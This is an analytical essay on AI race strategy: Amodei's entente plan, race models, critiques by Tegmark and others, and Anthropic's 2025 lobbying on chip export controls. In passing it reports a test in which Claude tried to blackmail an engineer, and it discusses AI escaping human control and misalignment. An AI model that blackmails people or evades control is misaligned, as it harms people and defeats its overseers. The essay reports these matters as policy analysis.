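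## Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei made his own case for a democratic lead in October 2024, three months after Altman's op-ed. It takes up a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his long essay on what could go well if people avoid the dangers of AI. Most of the essay describes what "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, might do for medicine, mental health and poor countries in the five to ten years after it arrives. He used the term to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

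Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to believe it would favour democracy or peace. AI can help either side in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to autocrats. He concluded that democracies had to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, both to avoid being overpowered by autocracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

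### The entente strategy

Amodei called his plan for gaining an advantage an "entente strategy". In a footnote he credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and said the paper laid out roughly the same plan.

In Amodei's proposal, a coalition of democracies would begin by securing its AI supply chain. It would scale quickly, which in practice means building bigger data centres and training bigger models as fast as possible. It would also block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. These steps would give the coalition a clear advantage, though perhaps a temporary one.

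The coalition would then use its advantage in AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick). It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until even the worst of them were better off taking the same bargain and giving up the competition.

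Amodei hoped the coalition could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hoped democracies with superior AI could provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block. He imagined every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

Under this offer, China's leaders would get better medicine and faster growth, but they would have to accept military inferiority and, if Amodei's hopes came true, a technology that helped their own citizens remove them. They would have good reason to keep competing for as long as they could, so the coalition would need to hold its lead for a long time. Amodei did not explain how a temporary advantage would become a lasting one, beyond saying that it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

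Amodei also recommended speed without saying when the coalition should stop or slow down to make its AI safe, although an essay about things going right will naturally say less about things going wrong. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he had wanted a secure lead partly so that the country could regulate its own companies strictly. Another writer had made the connection between a lead and safety four months before the essay.

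### The lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would decide which countries held military power. He pointed to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even allow a country to disable its enemy's nuclear weapons. He also thought China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms it needed from poorly guarded American labs.

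But Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would take over AI research and improve one another very quickly. Researchers would then have to make sure they could control systems much smarter than themselves. They might need to pause for six months during the explosion, or move much of their compute from making models more capable to making them safe. A country two months ahead of its rival could not do this without losing its lead, but a country two years ahead could.

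Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival when it finds a problem that takes nine months to fix. It can stop to fix the problem and still finish three months ahead. If it is only six months ahead, the same delay leaves it three months behind, and the rival may finish first with the same problem unfixed. So the developer with the shorter lead will probably cut the work short or skip it.

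This works only if the lead is real. If a rival has stolen the weights of a developer's best model, the developer's real lead is close to zero, even if that model looks 12 months ahead of anything the rival has released. The nine-month delay then gives the rival nine months to move ahead. Aschenbrenner worried about this, and thought a less cautious thief could even overtake the original lab. Whether American labs have been far enough ahead is an empirical question.

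**The rival must not speed up in response.** If China reacts to an American sprint by spending more and gains five months, the 12-month lead shrinks to seven months, which is too short for the nine-month fix. *Situational Awareness* was meant to alert the American government, which it could not do without Beijing hearing it too. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that Aschenbrenner made the dangerous world he described more likely by describing AI as a struggle for national survival.

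The leader must use its extra time for safety, but Aschenbrenner's military argument gives it a strong reason not to. If a lead of a few months could mean complete dominance, every month of testing reduces the leader's military advantage, and officials who wanted the lead for dominance will be reluctant to accept that.

Competition among American labs makes this harder. Anthropic could be a year ahead of every Chinese lab but only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI. If it alone stopped for nine months, Chinese labs would still be behind, but OpenAI would have passed it. To use the American lead over China for safety work, the leading American labs would need to slow down together under an agreement or a law, and the entente strategy included neither.

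### A mathematical model of the race

Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied the link between leads and safety more than ten years earlier. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

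The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a level of 0.7 succeeds 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 30 percent. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, for example, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers its score to the runner-up's capability. The runner-up could match that score only by taking no precautions, but its AI would then be certain to cause a disaster, so the runner-up has nothing to gain by trying. If the lead is only 0.3,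 the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead allows more safety. But the safety level in the model is the lead divided by enmity, so a strategy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. A coalition that seeks military superiority over China, and hopes autocracies will lose for good, makes second place much worse for China and so probably increases enmity. Amodei's carrot should reduce enmity, provided that China believes the offer and can accept it without surrendering. In this model, the carrot may therefore increase safety more than the stick.

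Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and that knowledge about capabilities can do the same. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

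The percentages depend heavily on μ, and nobody knows what value would fit real AI development, so they are not forecasts. When skill matters far more than cutting corners, the danger nearly disappears.

Knowing where each team stands makes the race more dangerous because close competitors find out that they are close. A leader that sees a rival just behind it will drop most of its precautions, while a team without this information has to choose precautions for an average race. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which is close to what OpenAI later promised in its Charter.

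The model also assumes two of the conditions for a useful lead. Capabilities are fixed from the start, so a rival cannot speed up in response to the leader. And because the winner gains nothing extra by finishing early, the leader always uses as much of its lead as it can for safety. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the model also does not account for the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest. The argument over the entente strategy is about those incentives.

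### Max Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT who works on AI safety, answered Amodei the same month. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that "scaling quickly" meant racing to AGI, and that if the West raced, China almost certainly would too. Both sides would then cut corners on safety. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

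His argument depends on the prediction that AGI will arrive before researchers can reliably control it. He thought they were mostly training models to avoid bad statements rather than bad goals. He also thought the first AGI would probably combine language models with other software, which would be even harder to make safe. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system.

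Tegmark proposed that countries instead develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as medicine or driving. Each government would set binding safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and a company would have to show that its AGI was controllable before deploying it. He wanted the standards to be quantitative, noting that regulators require jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. He argued that the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could later work together to make other countries follow them.

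One commenter objected that building tool AI was just another name for building AI safely, since Tegmark had defined tool AI as AI that people can control. The criticism is fair, though Tegmark's rule does specify who has to prove what. It does not make the proof easier to find.

A more important disagreement was about which outcome to fear most. Supporters of the entente strategy often worry that a dictatorship with powerful AI could last forever. Another commenter pointed out that this can happen only if people keep control of the AI, because otherwise the dictator loses control too. Suppose two people both think permanent dictatorship is 50 percent likely if humans stay in control. One is 90 percent confident that they will, so she puts the overall chance of dictatorship at 45 percent and the chance of losing control at 10 percent, and worries mainly about China. The other is only 20 percent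 confident, so he puts the chance of dictatorship at 10 percent and the chance of losing control at 80 percent, and worries mainly about that. They can therefore disagree about whether to race even if they agree about China.

Tegmark replied that even somebody who feared dictatorship more would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He also wrote that he had never heard a version of the "but China!" argument that made sense if the race was suicidal. He is right if losing control is nearly certain, but if it is only possible and a less careful rival is going to build AGI anyway, building it first may still be less dangerous. A third commenter took roughly this position, arguing that the United States should try hard to cooperate and keep something like the entente strategy, which was Amodei's first choice, in case China plainly refuses.

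### Katzke and Futerman's "Manhattan trap"

Aschenbrenner had dismissed an international treaty as "fanciful". He argued that if both governments understood AGI well enough to fear it, they would also understand that falling months behind could be permanent. Either could then break the treaty and race ahead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, used this reasoning to argue against racing. They accepted for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments were rational and knew this. They concluded from those assumptions that racing was extremely dangerous for the country that tried it.

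The immediate danger is war. A country that expects its rival to become able to disable its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman cited Amodei's "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as examples of what would alarm Beijing and Moscow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

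They could think of only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The Americans might hide their project, but the data centres and electricity it needed would make that very hard. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, which would mean the race was close and the United States had no lead to use for safety. A safety margin large enough to be useful may therefore also be large enough to provoke an attack.

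If the project survives, its builders may still lose control of the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman did not estimate how likely this was. They argued that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. They added that safety methods are most likely to fail during such a sudden jump. If the builders keep control, a company or a few officials would have overwhelming power over the rest of the country, which could end democracy there.

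Amodei could reply that he never predicted a sudden jump. He wrote that experiments, hardware and human institutions would limit how fast even a country of geniuses could change the world. Slower progress makes a panicked attack less likely, but it also weakens his strategy, because rivals have more time to catch up and military superiority is harder to achieve.

Whether governments could avoid the race depends on their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman thought superintelligence was a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to race only if the other does. In their made-up example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

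With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspectors could provide that much confidence. But the result depends on how bad the race is. If holding back together were worth only 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI. When the benefits of being first are larger than the perceived risks, both tend to speed up. When the risks look larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and they disagree mainly about how much governments fear the technology. *Infinite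 Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran with policy experts. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

Katzke and Futerman also gave an example that supports the other side. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20 percent chance that, if it does not build one, China will, with equally terrible results. A government concerned only with national survival would then build superintelligence. They answered that an agreement could reduce the 20 percent risk from China. Such an agreement would require some way to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development, and they thought the project's enormous data centres would reveal it. They admitted that this could change if developers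 learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating is strongest in those cases, because a secret project would be harder to detect.

RAND has since published a different approach, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The paper calls an all-out race to AGI a serious danger to American national security and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A country that can survive a difficult transition has less reason to panic about coming second.

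### What Amodei wanted the lead for

Amodei argued for scaling quickly because he thought democracies had to get powerful AI before autocracies did. The cures and economic growth he described are reasons to want the technology, but he thought market forces would bring many of these benefits anyway.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei took the dangers of AI itself seriously, writing that risks were the only thing standing between people and a very good future. But he did not treat them as a reason for the coalition to slow down. He wanted it to use its lead to gain military superiority and bargaining power, and the only limits he proposed in the entente strategy were on adversaries' access to chips and equipment. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy, but he did not say what should happen if such a policy required a lab to stop while the coalition needed it to scale quickly.

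Amodei's entente strategy justified speed by competition with autocracies instead of the safety-first rationale, which his Senate testimony had only extended. Anthropic had not abandoned that rationale in 2024, since its safety rules remained in force. But its next big campaign in Washington, for tighter controls on chip exports, was based on the part of the strategy meant to restrain China.

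## Anthropic's campaign for chip export controls in 2025

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger asked him in a Wall Street Journal op-ed to tighten the rules that keep advanced chips out of China. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

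Chips were the obvious place to apply pressure. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, which China cannot yet make well. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and the most advanced factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States and a few allies can therefore keep these chips from China, but they cannot do the same with electricity, engineers or ideas.

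In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected the labs to build what Amodei called powerful AI by 2027. They thought gains in AI would probably compound, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades. If so, delaying China by a few years at the right moment would be very valuable, even if China eventually learns to make its own chips.

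Amodei and Pottinger believed the existing controls were working. The head of a leading Chinese AI company had called the chip embargo his main obstacle, and the head of ASML expected China to lag 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chipmaking. But Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still buy American chips. Amodei and Pottinger wanted those countries to meet verifiable security standards, and to promise not to help China's AI efforts, before receiving any chips. They also wanted the largest data centres to stay in the United States and its closest partners.

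Sceptics said such terms would drive buyers to Huawei. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that the company seemed to be struggling to supply even China. That was a good answer for 2025, but it is weaker for the 2030s, because closing the Chinese market to Nvidia gives Huawei customers and a reason to improve.

They devoted one sentence to the dangers of AI itself, asking the administration to assess AI's national-security threats and "how they might be used against Americans". They did not mention AI that its makers cannot control.

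### Why cheaper models would not reduce the need for chips

Two weeks after the op-ed, DeepSeek released R1. The company had reported training the underlying model, V3, for about $6 million, and investors wondered why anyone would need so many expensive chips. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. The same reasoning threatened the case for export controls, because restricting chips achieves little if a rival can do without them.

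In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the investors had misunderstood what happens when AI gets cheaper. He gave an illustrative example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. If a new technique then doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40 percent for $5 million. But a company with $10 million will usually still spend it all to get a better model, because the improvement is so valuable, perhaps the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. Efficiency therefore lets everyone do more with their chips without reducing how many they want.

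He also denied that DeepSeek's costs were surprising. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year. In his generous estimate, V3 was about half as good on the scaling curve as American models developed a year earlier. Together, the fourfold fall in cost and the twofold gap in quality would make a model eight times cheaper without any unusual breakthrough. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek's $6 million was roughly what the trend predicted.

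The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which would cost around $1 billion, and Amodei estimated that the major American labs had within two or three times that number. He was defending his own industry and would not give Sonnet's exact cost. His main point does not depend on that cost, since a company that needed a billion dollars' worth of chips had hardly shown that chips were unimportant.

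Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He therefore expected well-enforced controls to determine which of two worlds came about.

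Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI. He called this a bipolar world and did not expect it to stay balanced, because China had a larger industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. In this unipolar world, AI systems might help build even smarter ones, and the allies might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

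His figures also show why he needed that last step. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, it improves sixteenfold in two years, so a lab limited to 50,000 chips would need a little over two years to do what takes a million chips today, provided it learns the same techniques as everybody else. The controls would therefore mainly delay when that lab reaches any given level of ability. A two-year delay would settle something permanently only if the leader used those years to get too far ahead to be caught.

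To get out of China's reach, the United States would have to let AI speed up the development of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted an American lead as much as Amodei did, had identified this as the period when researchers might have to stop for six months to keep control of their systems. Amodei described it only as an opportunity and mentioned neither misalignment nor loss of control. He used the word "existentially" to describe the importance of export controls. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the choice he offered as "all powerful American-owned AI as opposed to all powerful Chinese-owned AI".

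The case for controls also depends heavily on his timeline for AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* recounts a January 2026 Foreign Affairs argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that the right policy on chips depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to level off for a long time. They favoured controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is within reach. If progress levels off, China has time to build its own chips, and the United States may have lost a market for a short delay that didn't affect the outcome.

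### Amodei's answer to the charge that he was fuelling a race

Soon after the essay appeared, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls, given that people concerned about AI safety, including Amodei himself, had warned against races for years.

Amodei said the two views were not really opposed. If the United States and China were about even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Opponents of American safety laws argued that China would jump ahead if American labs slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". His solution was for the United States to build a lead. If it were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

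He then distinguished two ways for a country to stay ahead. It can accelerate, which leaves less time to be careful, or hold back its rival, which widens the gap without reducing that time. He expected to need some of both and said the trade-offs were real.

This is the best safety argument for export controls, and he had left it out of both the op-ed and the essay. He told Schneider he had long believed it but was talking about it for the first time. But he had made a similar argument in 2023, when he told senators that secure chip supplies would give the country room to regulate its companies.

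Amodei also argued that a law could address competition among the American labs because it can bind every Western lab at once, whereas the United States and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy". His plan therefore needs both export controls to create a margin over China and a law to make the labs use part of that margin for safety.

He was sceptical about agreements with Beijing but thought the United States should try for them, and guessed that treaties might make things "10% safer". He said two competing superpowers would pause only if somebody showed convincingly that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation. Nobody had yet done so, and he thought people who wanted a pause should make producing that evidence their "number one task". But outsiders cannot run most of the relevant experiments, because the labs own the models. In 2023 Anthropic had given the search for such evidence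 as one of its reasons for existing.

Amodei thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve over China, and only if China failed to steal the best models. He described Anthropic's security at the time as "relatively ordinary" for a tech company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for defences against foreign states only once its models became much more capable.

Whether Amodei was fuelling a race depends partly on how China responds to the controls. When Schneider raised Nvidia's argument that the controls send Chinese buyers to Huawei, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. But he called that timescale "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. He also wanted to offer China something in return. American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for developing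 cancer drugs or researching energy, while blocking questions about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines. He wanted the United States to negotiate some kind of international governance from a position of strength, and said the plan could not be just to "crush our adversaries".

### The March 2025 submission to the White House

A month after the interview, Anthropic had a chance to ask for both halves of the plan, because the Trump administration had invited ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March, a week before OpenAI. Anthropic expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and made requests in six areas.

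Anthropic first asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which had been evaluating Anthropic's models by agreement, and to build up the staff and secure computers needed to examine any powerful model, American or foreign. Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 was less capable but had answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious.

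Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require AI developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. This was the closest Anthropic came to asking for a rule that would bind itself. But the proposal depended on evidence that the government did not yet have the means to gather.

Anthropic's requests on exports were much more specific. It wanted to ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the existing limits. The H20 is weak at initial training but very good at generating text, which had become more important because of the reinforcement learning used for models like R1. In this method, a model generates many answers, and the training reinforces those that score well. Much of the computing is spent generating the answers.

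Anthropic wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without a licence. The threshold was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, and orders below it did not count towards a country's cap. Thirty orders of that size would have matched DeepSeek's entire reported stock. Anthropic also asked for more money for the officials who enforce the controls, and for export limits on certain model weights.

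Its third area was security at the labs, since a thief who takes a finished model gets the benefit of all the chips used to train it. Anthropic proposed shared intelligence on threats, faster security clearances and new standards for protecting data centres. Its last proposal in this area was a study of what might be needed for "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act on their own for long periods. This is the only request in the ten-page document that concerns the risk of an AI escaping its makers' control, though Anthropic may partly have meant control over who gets hold of the model.

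The remaining requests would help the industry grow or help the government track its effects. Anthropic expected a single training run to need about five gigawatts by 2027 and wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by then. It wanted federal agencies to find every task in which their employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to those tasks. It also wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses how they used AI, and officials to study how AI might change the tax base.

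The 50-gigawatt energy target was meant to speed up AI development in the United States. By figures Anthropic later gave the Senate, it was more than the country's net addition to generating capacity in 2024. Anthropic therefore asked for both of Amodei's ways of staying ahead, holding China back and accelerating at home, but not for the law that would make labs use the lead for safety.

### How it compared with OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz's criticism

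Anthropic's submission was calmer than OpenAI's. It mentioned China or the Chinese six times, compared with more than thirty in OpenAI's. Anthropic did not ask for relief from state laws or copyright claims. It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI had suggested "reimagining", and favored more caution in selling American chips abroad. But its submission also opened with American "dominance", and outside a footnote it used the word "safety" only in the names of government institutes.

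In *AI #107*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the submission a "least you can do" agenda. He wrote that, apart from the export controls, nearly every request imposed no costs or requirements on anyone outside the government. Anthropic did not even suggest requiring companies to tell the government when they train a frontier model. Mowshowitz supported almost all of the proposals but found them far too small for a company that expected a technology with catastrophic and existential risks within a few years. A week later, in *OpenAI #11*, he wrote that he had especially disliked "how aggressively" Anthropic had sidelined existential risk.

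Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* gave a different impression, saying that Anthropic had emphasised the risks but asked for nothing particularly stringent. The two accounts are compatible, because the risks Anthropic emphasised were what criminals or foreign states could do with AI. Mowshowitz objected that it left out what AI might do against everyone's wishes.

He later softened his view, calling the submission "relatively strong" in *More on Various AI Action Plans*. He thought Anthropic was "strategically biting their tongue" because the administration did not want to hear about existential risk. This is plausible, and some of the requests would help with dangers that Anthropic did not name, since a government that can test models for bioweapons risks can learn to test them for deception. But officials cannot take those other dangers into account if nobody tells them about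 them.

### Gulf money

In its submission, Anthropic warned that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies with cheap energy. It wrote that companies that moved their training or model weights to such countries would risk theft and coercion. Four months later, WIRED published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

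Amodei admitted that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it. But "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", he wrote, was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region because, unlike a purely financial stake, they would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

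The distinction makes sense, because a minority shareholder cannot seize a data centre in Virginia. OpenAI had gone further by helping to build a computing centre in the Emirates. But investors can still gain influence indirectly, particularly when a company hopes they will invest again, and Amodei acknowledged that risk in the same message.

The memo shows Anthropic's priorities. Amodei had argued in public that democracies must keep authoritarian governments from gaining power through AI. When that aim conflicted with keeping Anthropic at the frontier, he accepted some gain for autocrats. Here the old safety-first rationale, which rested on the need for a careful lab at the frontier, outweighed the newer argument about democracies.

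### Anthropic's evidence to Congress

On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, testified to the House committee on competition with China. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) said the United States could win the race to powerful AI, but called winning "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right". Sam Altman had argued in 2024 that democracies had to prevail before the world could keep AI's risks down. Clark's wording is more careful because it allows that a country could win the race and still end in disaster.

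The committee paid more attention to loss of control than Anthropic had in its submission. According to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned about AI that had escaped human control. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an Anthropic test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Politicians at a hearing on beating China were evidently willing to discuss loss of control, which weakens the excuse that Washington would not listen.

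By September, when Clark sent written answers to the committee's further questions, the export campaign had suffered a defeat. The administration had restricted exports of the H20 in April, then decided in July to license them. In August, The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025), which FDD also published, warned that people might remember the decision as the moment America surrendered its technological advantage.

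Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, cited an estimate that Nvidia's H20 generated text 20 percent faster than its H100 and about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The United States did not allow Nvidia to sell the H100 to China. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of the year. Clark also reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. This is some evidence that the controls worked, though it came from press reports, and a single failed attempt does not show how long the problem will last.

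Clark had good evidence that DeepSeek was less careful than Anthropic. Anthropic had tested an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists considered concerning. R1 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Representative Haley Stevens had written in her question that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but by Clark's figures Claude refused only about half of them. The difference between the companies is one of degree, and a policy that relied on American models being safe would assume too much.

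He estimated that the updated R1 was about six months behind the American frontier in most areas. Amodei had hoped for a two-year lead and planned to spend six months of it on safety, which would have used up the entire lead if it was only six months.

Seth Moulton, a Democrat, asked how the country could establish international norms for the military use of AI. Clark recommended tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI by American national security agencies and a permanent legal basis for the government's testing centre. He said the controls would preserve America's "bargaining position", but he did not say what the country should offer to do or not do.

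Anthropic did ask for something more binding elsewhere. In July, its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for "AI development transparency standards" as well as strict export controls. In September, it endorsed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A transparency law lets outsiders see whether a lab is being careful, but it does not require the lab to use any of its lead to be more careful.

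### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another place where Anthropic did not offer its services.

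The company explained that Chinese law could compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. It said they could also use Claude for distillation and to compete worldwide with American and allied technology companies. The last reason is commercial, although it fits the belief that whoever supplies the world's AI will shape it.

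Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the ban as a first for an American AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that it might cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The ban is evidence that Anthropic was sincere, since a company that used China only as a sales pitch would have kept the customers. But it restricted only Anthropic's sales, and the company could still train its next model as quickly as it liked.

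The ban also seems hard to reconcile with what Amodei had told Schneider in February. He had said that American companies should rent their models to Chinese users for drug development and other peaceful work, which he called "a useful form of trade". Under the new rule, a Chinese-owned biotech firm in Singapore could not use Claude even to develop drugs. Perhaps Anthropic had concluded that it could not tell peaceful customers from dangerous ones. Either way, it had for the time being given up the part of the plan that gave China a reason to accept second place.

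### Chhabra's testimony to the Senate

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. Chhabra had himself worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important factor the United States could control.

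Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made a hundred times as many of them. But China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and its industrial base was more than twice as large. If both countries had equally good AI, China might be able to put it to military use faster. His comparison gave some support to Amodei's claim that a bipolar world would not stay balanced.

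He wanted to keep the ban on Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell class, and to refuse China the slightly older H200. He also wanted the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and stop servicing the machines that Chinese factories already had. Equipment matters even more than chips in the long run, because a country with a full set can keep making chips for years. Finally, he asked the government to consider applying restrictions like Anthropic's customer ban to the whole industry, which would also have kept Anthropic from losing that business to competitors.

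Chhabra's fourth recommendation was the only one about safety. He proposed that the United States and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI" and urge developers to test models before release and publish the results. He expected the standards to make allies prefer American products. He listed misaligned behaviour among the risks of Chinese models, and said that leading Chinese labs, unlike most major American ones, did not routinely publish their tests for it. The criticism was fair, but he did not say that American models might be misaligned too, although a congressman had asked Anthropic about Claude's attempt at blackmail five months earlier.

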